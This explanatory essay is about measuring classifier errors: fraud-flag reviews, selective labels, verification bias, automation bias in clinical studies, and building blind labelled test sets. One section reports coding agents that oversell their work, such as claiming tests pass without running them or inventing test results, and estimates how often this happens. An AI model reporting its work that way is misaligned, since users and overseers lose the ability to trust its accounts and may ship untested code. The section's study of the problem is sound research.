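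The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and then began to review the old ones. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases since October 2013, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and decided that 20,965 were not fraud. A wider review of the 62,784 cases without an appeal ended in August 2017. It reversed 43,928 of them, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

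| Review | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| 2017, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |
| 2017, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| 2017, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% and 70% figures differ mainly because the two reviews covered different kinds of case. The 2016 review covered findings that the computer had made alone (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The 2017 total also includes findings that investigators had handled. Those were right more often, although investigators had still let nearly 10,000 wrong ones stand.

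This does not explain the whole gap, because the share of cases reversed was lower in 2017 even among computer-only findings. If the 22,427 cases from 2016 are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. The first batch would then not have been representative even of purely automated findings, and anyone who applied its 93% reversal rate to all the flagged cases would have overestimated the number of false accusations.

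In most of the reversed cases, the claimants had still received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS would therefore have scored better as a detector of overpayments than as a detector of fraud. By May 2017, 72% of that year's reversals concerned averaged wages, a method the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which employers often did not. Some of the reversed cases may therefore have been real fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

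Michigan Public's *State review* described the 2016 result as the system being wrong 93% of the time. That is true of the flags the agency reviewed, so their precision was about 7%. The false positive rate is a different measure, the share of all honest claims that MiDAS flagged. If, for illustration, the 22,427 flags had come from a pool containing a million honest claims, the false positive rate would have been 2.1%, and MiDAS would have handled almost 98% of honest claimants correctly.

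Neither review examined claims that MiDAS had passed, so neither could show how much fraud it missed. Years later, auditors found that the agency had overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023).

### Outcomes that appear on only one branch

Sometimes the true outcome becomes known without anyone having to label it, as when a borrower repays or defaults, or a patient falls ill or stays well. But the decision often determines whether anyone can observe the outcome, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of judges, who learn whether a defendant returns to court only if they grant release. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective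 Labels Problem* (2020) adds that employers see the job performance only of the people they hire.

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant its classifier flags as likely to default. The lender can fill in the bottom row of the table later, when unflagged borrowers either default (misses) or repay (true negatives). The top row stays empty because refused applicants have no loan to repay, so the lender never sees a false positive. The chat company has the opposite problem, because its reviewers see every false positive and no misses.

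Hidden errors may also harm different people than visible ones do. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the defaults a lender can see cost the lender money, while the refusals it cannot assess mostly hurt the applicants. A lender that improves its classifier by studying its losses has no comparable record of the applicants it wrongly refused.

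Selective labels also make it hard to compare a new classifier with an organisation's current practice. D'Amour once worked with a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers. The company could check whether a borrower had defaulted when the new system rejected someone the officers had approved, but not when it approved someone they had rejected, because no loan had been made.

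Evaluators can still work out how much difference the missing outcomes could make. Suppose the system would approve 500 applicants whom the officers refused. It adds 500 misses if all of them would have defaulted, and avoids 500 of the officers' false positives if all would have repaid. The records are consistent with anything from one extreme to the other. D'Amour describes how a randomised trial of two lending policies can narrow the range, because each policy reveals outcomes for some applicants whom the other would have refused.

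An outcome can also be misleading when the decision changes it. If a hospital's classifier flags a patient as high-risk and early treatment prevents the disease, a later check of the records would count the correct flag as a false alarm.

### Verification bias

Suppose the chat company's reviewers check a random 1% of the unflagged conversations, or 972, as well as every flagged one. Those 972 will include about 2 of the 200 misses. If the company calculates its measures from the checked conversations alone, it gets the values in the right-hand column below.

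| | All conversations | Checked conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 800 | 800 |
| False positives | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Misses | 200 | 2 |
| True negatives | 97,020 | 970 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 99.8% |
| Specificity | 98% | 32.9% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 28.8% |

The reviewers checked every flagged case but only a hundredth of the unflagged ones. Sensitivity therefore looks almost perfect, because most of the misses were never counted, and specificity looks very low, because most of the true negatives weren't counted either. Precision is unaffected because it is calculated only from flagged cases.

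This distortion, called verification bias, can hide very large differences between classifiers. In World B, where the classifier catches 1,830 harmful conversations and misses 3,170, the same procedure would find about 32 of the misses and give a sensitivity of 98.3% (1,830 out of 1,862), although the true figure is 36.6%. In the other world the company would see 99.8%, and it would probably be satisfied with either result. An analyst can correct the figures by counting each checked unflagged conversation a hundred times, but an estimate based on two misses is very uncertain.

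Medical researchers know the problem well, because the best reference standards are often invasive. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) exceeds a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. Similarly, in a study of lung scans for blood clots described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, the reference standard. For the other 74, the investigators relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later, which is a different and possibly weaker standard.

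Verification bias was common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and an older review that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes the same problem outside medicine, in two of the studies behind a method that American police use to recognise drug-impaired people. Researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had already failed the officers' assessment, so the results could not include anyone who had taken drugs but passed.

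### Counting every unflagged case as negative

The company can make a related mistake without checking any unflagged cases. It records the 800 confirmed conversations as harmful and everything else as harmless. This completes the table, with no misses, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98%. Only the sensitivity and the prevalence are appreciably wrong, and nothing in the company's records contradicts them.

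In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) write that the most naive assumption is that all unlabelled cases are negative, but that people often make it because it lets them use standard methods. Researchers who work on databases of facts call it the closed-world assumption, meaning that any statement missing from the database counts as false. But a case can lack a positive label either because it is negative or because it is a positive that nobody has identified. For example, medical records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis.

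Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) warn in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that the assumption can also make an organisation choose the worse of two classifiers. Suppose a new classifier flags everything the company's old one does and also catches the 200 harmful conversations that the old one missed. The company's records list those 200 conversations as harmless, so they count as new false alarms. Measured against the records, the new classifier's precision is 26.8%, lower than the old one's 28.8%, but its true precision is 33.6%. Sensitivity appears to be 100% for both, so the company would keep the old classifier for its higher apparent precision.

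Claesen and colleagues show how to estimate the true table when the known positives are a random sample of all positives and the analyst knows roughly how many other positives remain hidden. The company's known positives are not a random sample, because the old classifier selected them.

### Retraining on reviewed cases

Many organisations train the next version of a classifier on reviewed cases, so the new version can miss the same kinds of cases as the old one. Suppose most of the 200 missed conversations are in Portuguese. If the company retrains on its 2,780 reviewed conversations, the training data will contain almost no examples of harmful advice in Portuguese. If the company adds the unflagged conversations as harmless examples, the new version will be trained to let such advice through. Either way, reviewers of its flags will again see few harmful conversations in Portuguese, and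 the next round of training data will have the same gap.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with a small example that retraining on accepted cases alone can lead as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. In lending terms, suppose there are two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay, and nine in ten are of the second kind. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it makes the first kind look safer and the second kind look riskier. With repayment data on everyone, the best setting is zero, which treats both kinds alike. But at any setting above zero, the lender refuses the second kind, so only the first kind supplies data. Because those borrowers all repay, retraining raises the number to its maximum. The lender ends up refusing 90% of the applicants who would have repaid, and its loan book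 shows no defaults.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that screens Pinterest posts for low quality. The model passes posts with low scores and sends the rest to human reviewers, so the company labels passed posts mainly through audit samples. Gao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing past cases for retraining, and measured what share of low-quality posts the retrained model missed if it passed the lower-scoring half. The model missed 15.6% after retraining on a representative random selection, and 71.9% after retraining that concentrated on its known errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate to the distorted set of labels that screening produces.

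Retraining reduced misses, by an amount that depended on how cases were selected. Over six monthly rounds, a model that was never retrained missed 21.7% on average, compared with 17.7% with random selection and 13.3% with a more carefully balanced selection. The system records whether each label came from ordinary review or from an audit, and how likely the audit was to pick that case. Without that record, nobody could tell afterwards which parts of the traffic the labels represent.

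### Overselling by coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change software. They sometimes oversell their work, for example by reporting that all tests pass when they have not run any. Users' complaints are a poor way to count such cases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an analysis of 20,574 sessions, defines a failure as a breakdown "made visible through developer pushback". Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* measure likewise scores an agent's answer as accepted unless the developer's next message pushes back. Both are reasonable measures of what developers notice, but a false report that convinces the developer produces no pushback, so it is left out of the first measure's failures and counts as a success on the second.

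In 2026, researchers had an LLM judge check the transcripts of 8,600 real sessions for claims that would lead a reasonable user to believe the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript supported. Some sessions came from the researchers' own use of coding agents and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. A case was severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result.

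The researchers checked the judge while they developed its instructions. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases it had flagged as severe and rewrote the instructions accordingly. They also compared its verdicts with their own hand labels on a small set of transcripts. Then they had a second language model argue against every severe flag and decide whether to overturn it, and they reviewed the disagreements themselves.

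Almost all of this effort went into finding false positives, which the researchers said they particularly wanted to avoid. Reading the severe flags cannot reveal a severe case that the judge did not flag as severe. The second model checked only severe flags, so it could remove cases from the count but never add one. Only the hand-labelled transcripts could expose a missed case, and a small set would contain few severe cases. At a rate of 1.8%, 100 randomly chosen sessions would include about two.

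The judge probably also missed some severe cases. Its instructions were to treat a case as not severe whenever the evidence was unclear. The researchers found that misleading omissions were harder to catch than false statements, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something absent. A transcript also does not always show whether a skipped test mattered. The 1.8% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If every remaining flag is correct but the judge catches only half of the severe cases, the true rate is 3.6%.

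## Why people accept wrong outputs

So far the company's reviewers have judged every flagged conversation correctly. In practice, they know the classifier has flagged a conversation before they read it, which can change their verdict. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of the medical evidence, traces the idea to aviation research.

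The bias takes two forms, which *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. For example, a reviewer might read a harmless flagged conversation and confirm it as harmful, leaving the classifier's false positive uncorrected. An error of omission is failing to act because no output prompted action. This happens when a reviewer skims an unflagged conversation and passes the harmful advice in it, so the false negative isn't caught.

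Both forms distort the company's figures as well as its decisions. If reviewers wrongly confirm one in ten of the 1,980 false positives, the company will count 998 harmful conversations among the flagged ones instead of 800, and calculate precision as 36% rather than 29%.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

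| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. But nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the harm from wrong ones with the loss of help from right ones. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than in systems that clinics use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often radiologists are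 misled this badly at work.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 Swedish doctors and medical students on 21 photographs of eardrums. They diagnosed the photographs first alone, as a baseline, and then with an invented AI diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs where the invented diagnosis was right, and fell from 41% to 25% on the three where it was wrong. Because most of the invented diagnoses were right, overall accuracy still rose, from 64% to 75%.

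Participants had given 322 correct answers on the photographs with a wrong AI diagnosis, and they changed 174 of those (54%) to incorrect ones. They would have changed some anyway, since they abandoned 9% of their correct answers even when the AI diagnosis matched. The photographs with wrong diagnoses were also harder, so participants were probably less sure of their first answers. Still, the rise from 9% to 54% is too large for second thoughts alone to explain.

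Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, distinguished errors of omission, where people overlook what an AI system misses, from errors of commission, where they accept its false alarms. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases, and on those the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, meaning they overlooked more cancers. It had wrongly marked another 14 cases as suspicious, but on those the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false marks did not increase their false alarms.

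The higher specificity may be related to how the system displays its marks. Each carries a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score could reassure a reader who would otherwise worry. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly identified a suspicious area on it unaided, but only two did with the marks visible. Eye-tracking gave some support to the idea that readers search less when nothing is marked. On the cancers that the system missed, readers made slightly fewer fixations per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

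False AI marks mislead people, especially beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they could not see the marks, and 23% when they could. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the marks.

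Written advice has a similar effect. For a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

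The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the cases contained an error, so if the errors lowered scores only in those cases, they lowered them by about 28 points on average.

### Whether automation is the cause

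Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that any wrong information has this effect. If they are right, a colleague's note with the same mistakes would have misled the physicians just as badly, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for an ordinary problem with advice. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot test this, because all the advice in it came from ChatGPT.

Another control group could separate the effect of wrong information from the effect of trust in the machine. Its members would receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. If they scored as badly as the physicians who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, wrong information would be the whole explanation. If they scored better, trust in the machine would account for the difference. A group with no advice would also help, because the 14-point difference is between physicians given wrong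 advice and those given right advice, and physicians working alone might have scored anywhere in between.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice harmed diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, which supports the reply. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but all the advice in that experiment was correct.

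A physician and an AI system can make the same mistake independently because the case is hard, just as two classifiers can. Testing whether physicians copy the AI therefore requires a comparison with cases where they can't see its output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), an AI system produced suggestions during 260 simulated consultations but displayed them in only some. When the system was wrong, the 13 physicians made the same mistake in 56% of consultations with the suggestion visible and in 39% with it hidden. Most of the shared mistakes made with the suggestion visible would probably have happened without it, so blaming the AI for all of them would overstate its influence. The 17-point gap could itself be due to chance, because so few consultations were involved.

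I find nothing in these experiments that rescues human review if Zwaan and colleagues are right.

A reviewer who has seen a wrong output is more likely to repeat the error. The reason is disputed, and it affects which remedies will work. If advice from any source has this effect, warnings about AI will do little. Having people judge cases without seeing the output, as the next section describes, should help either way.

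### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reported that physicians went on trusting a useless AI system even after seeing its results. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. The AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

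In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups.

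The physicians' treatment choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, because the treatment worked and more of the first group received it. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group and ignore the totals. A lender that learns only from the loans it grants has a similar problem.

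That explanation does not cover the second experiment, in which the treatment had no effect. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the totals were the same for both labels. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the treatment at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and about 8 in the second, and may have judged the treatment by those counts.

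Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the system was experimental or validated. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it cannot show how much of the mistaken belief in the treatment came from the AI. An earlier version with ordinary internet users produced the same pattern without explicitly presenting the classification as AI-based, which again suggests that the label mattered more than its source.

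### Rejecting correct advice

Systems in actual use are right much more often than the ones in most of these experiments, and people who use them can do better overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The investigators could estimate sensitivity because they also counted the cancers found between screening rounds. Readers may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI missed them, but the AI helped them find a larger number of others.

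When a system is usually right, rejecting its advice can cause more errors than accepting it. In the eardrum study, participants who started with a wrong answer and then saw a correct AI diagnosis still gave a wrong answer in 746 of 1,530 cases (49%). By comparison, wrong advice seems to have caused 174 wrong answers. Participants were about as likely to resist good advice as to follow bad advice, but good advice was much more common.

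*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study with a working AI system, found the same imbalance. Clinicians initially disagreed with the system in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right 95.9% of the time when they then accepted its recommendation and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. Across all assessments, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the recommendation and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the system had agreed with the clinician's original diagnosis, so deference to it cannot explain those 33 errors.

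The same people can accept incorrect outputs and reject correct ones. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants rejected about one in six of the correct recommendations and accepted half of the incorrect ones, even though they reported trusting the incorrect ones less.

Bad outputs can also make people distrust a system when it is right. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an AI assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians said they lost confidence in it when its responses did not fit the case, and they ignored many recommendations that would have helped. The chat company faces the same risk because seven in ten of its flags are false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may start dismissing harmful conversations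 too.

### Why rare cases are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) attributes this partly to searchers giving up sooner on each image and demanding more evidence before they report a target.

Reviewers are partly right to demand more evidence of harm when the classifier hasn't flagged a conversation. Suppose a reviewer notices a phrase that is five times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. In a flagged conversation, the phrase raises the probability of harm from the company's base rate of 28.8% to about 67%. In an unflagged one, it raises the probability from 0.2% to only about 1%. A reviewer who passes the unflagged conversation will usually be right, but one who always reasons this way will also pass most of the harmful conversations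 that the classifier missed.

The classifier makes this worse by removing most of the harmful conversations. They are one in 100 before it runs and about one in 486 among those it leaves unflagged. A reviewer checking the unflagged conversations for misses therefore sees harmful ones much less often than a reviewer reading a random sample of all conversations. The first reviewer also knows that the classifier found nothing in the conversations being checked.

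Patterson and Kunar tested rarity and automated messages together. They asked 152 people without medical expertise to search 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated aid pointed out 20 of the cancers and raised 90 false alarms. Overall, participants missed more cancers when the aid had not pointed them out. The gap was wider when every image carried a message, so that a cancer the aid had missed appeared beside the words "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Participants missed the fewest cancers with an aid that showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest.

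One of the four versions did not fit the pattern. In that version, people missed more when the message "Cancer Likely" appeared than when no message did, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They also had no group that searched without an aid. But their results suggest that an organisation should avoid marking unflagged cases as "safe" or "cleared" if it wants people to check them properly.

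Reviewers are also hard to test when positives are rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. Even without AI, they had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the radiologists who had made the original screening assessments. Other differences between the study and the clinic may have contributed, but reviewers who do well on a test with many positives may still miss many of the positives in their ordinary work.

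### Explanations and nudges

A common proposal is to show people why a system reached its output, so that they can spot a bad reason. Rainey and colleagues showed radiographers and students X-rays with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI system, and then the system's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The system was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved the participants' accuracy, but not when the system was wrong.

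Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

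This is encouraging, but the traffic light may work less well outside the trial. Its colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families. The researchers had planted the errors, so the rating models were not especially likely to share them. When a language model makes an error by itself, other models often make it too, so a traffic light could show green beside a wrong recommendation and make it more convincing. The physicians also received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which helped.

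### What a human check can certify

A reviewer can settle an individual case with evidence that does not depend on the classifier, such as a biopsy or an employer's week-by-week wage records. A reviewer's agreement with the output is much weaker evidence. In Michigan, the agency later reversed nearly 10,000 fraud findings that investigators had let stand.

Reviewers can confirm wrong flags, so the share they confirm doesn't measure the classifier's precision either. If the company's reviewers approved all 2,780 flags without reading them, the classifier's apparent precision would be 100%. Sánchez points out that when people almost never overrule a system, they may be accepting its outputs uncritically, but the system may also be accurate or the cases easy.

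Checking unflagged cases produces a similar error in the count of misses. In World B, a random sample of 972 unflagged conversations would contain about 32 harmful ones. Suppose reviewers find 71% of these when they work unaided and 39% when they can see that the classifier did not flag them, the same figures as for the mammogram readers. Even if they never mistake a harmless conversation for a harmful one, the company would estimate about 2,250 misses in the first case and 1,240 in the second, when the true number is 3,170. It would therefore estimate the classifier's sensitivity at about 45% or 60%, when it is really 36.6%.

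People who handle one case at a time also have trouble noticing an error rate. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, recommends that each institution regularly test its AI system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

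Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Sánchez reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including most AI-enabled medical devices. Awareness may not be enough to prevent overreliance. The 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had all taken a course on judging AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

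## How a labelled answer set is built and how large it must be

To measure its classifier's errors, the company needs labels that the classifier has not influenced. An answer set supplies them, and building one takes seven steps:

1. Write down what counts as a positive.
2. Draw cases at random from those the classifier meets in use.
3. Label them without looking at the classifier's output.
4. Have a second person label the same cases, and settle the differences.
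5. Set aside one part for tuning the classifier, and leave the rest untouched.
6. Run the finished classifier on the untouched part.
7. Count the four outcomes and calculate the measures.

A company that skips a step still gets a complete table and a plausible sensitivity, so the omission is easy to overlook.

### Defining a positive and drawing the cases

"Harmful advice" is too vague to label. If the assistant recommends a wrong dose but tells the user to ask a pharmacist, two careful people could disagree about whether that is harmful. Without a written rule, some of the classifier's apparent errors will only reflect how a labeller understood "harmful".

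Changing the definition of what a classifier should flag can turn correct flags into errors. AI-text detectors, for example, are classifiers that flag text written by language models. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 64–80% of abstracts that somebody had only lightly edited with AI, and its competitor GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Those flags are true positives at a university that bans all use of AI, but false positives at one that lets students correct their grammar with AI.

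A random draw gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so proportions in the sample estimate proportions among all conversations. If staff instead gather complaints, old flags and memorable examples, the set will mostly contain harm that somebody has already noticed, and the classifier's sensitivity will probably look too high. A ready-made public collection consists of somebody else's cases, and the classifier's error rates may be different on those. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of AI-text detection on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, found that a single threshold produced very different false positive rates on different kinds of text.

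### Labelling blind, and labelling twice

Labellers who see the classifier's output tend to copy it, and its mistakes then count as correct. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) collected more than 7,000 labels from 410 people, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they moved the labels towards the model's. The model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some categories when measured against labels from people who saw the suggestions than against labels from unaided people.

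Labellers can still look at the classifier's output after choosing their own labels. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, describe a reviewer who labelled each incident report from its text alone, then saw how three language models had classified it, and then made a final decision. This can catch labellers' mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what remarks reveal about the speaker, a model flagged the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human labellers had missed.

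But if the second look covers only cases where the person and the model disagree, labels can only change in the model's favour, and nobody rechecks the mistakes that both made. The company should therefore keep the blind labels and calculate error rates from both the blind and the revised labels. It can also recheck a random sample of the cases where the person and the model agreed.

A single labeller's slips and habits are invisible until somebody else labels the same cases. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, used LLM judges to decide whether other models had refused to help with scientific misconduct. To check the judges, three people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses. Meguimtsop and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

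kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The correction for chance matters most when positives are rare. If two labellers each marked a random 1% of the company's conversations as harmful, they would agree on 98% of all the conversations, but their kappa would be zero. In the misconduct study, pairs of people reached a kappa between 0.85 and 0.89. The two LLM judges reached 0.86 and 0.87 against the labels that the people agreed on, so they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

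The labellers then settle their disagreements by rereading the written definition, or a third person decides. Where the definition doesn't cover a case, they amend it and relabel any earlier cases the change affects. They keep the disputed cases because those are often the hardest, and dropping them would make the classifier look better than it is. Two people can also agree on a wrong label, which a later section covers.

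### Keeping one part untouched

Tuning includes every choice made after looking at results, such as the threshold, the wording of a prompt, or which classifier to adopt. Suppose the company writes 20 versions of its classifier's prompt, all with a true sensitivity of 80%, and tries each on the same 100 harmful conversations. Some versions will catch more than 80 by luck, and if their errors are independent, the best will catch about 87 on average. The company adopts that version and reports a sensitivity of 87%, but on 100 new harmful conversations the same version would catch about 80.

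The inflation is smaller when the versions tend to miss the same conversations, but the company can't tell how large it is without cases that it didn't use to choose between them. If the company changes something in response to the result on the untouched part, that part becomes tuning data too, and the next test needs new cases.

Duplicates can also spoil the split, because one copy may end up in the tuning set and another in the test set. For a comparison of AI-text detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) started with 200 restaurant reviews and had 100 left after removing duplicates.

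Before the final run, the company fixes the classifier's version and threshold and decides how to count cases without a clear verdict, because a tester who chooses the counting rule after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the classifier look better. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors, two of which sometimes describe a text as "mixed". It counted that verdict as a miss when AI had written the whole text. Counting it as a catch would also have been defensible, and would have lowered the miss rate of one detector, Pangram, from 10.1% to 6.1% in one of the tests.

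### Labels known by construction

For some tasks, human labellers are a poor source of ground truth. Few readers can reliably tell whether a language model wrote an essay, but testers can collect texts whose origin they already know. They can use texts published before language models could write fluently, which are certainly human, and texts they generated themselves with a model.

Jabarian and Imas built their answer set from 1,992 human texts from before 2020, about half of them excerpts from novels and the rest news articles, blogs, reviews and résumés. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every text. They then ran three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source one, on the whole collection. The table gives the detectors' error rates at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at thresholds tuned separately for each genre. The ranges for misses at the fixed threshold cover the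 four language models, and the ranges at tuned thresholds also cover the genres.

| Detector | False positive rate at 0.5 | Miss rate at 0.5 | False positive rate, tuned | Miss rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0–0.8% | 0–2.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0–2.4% | 0–7.0% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

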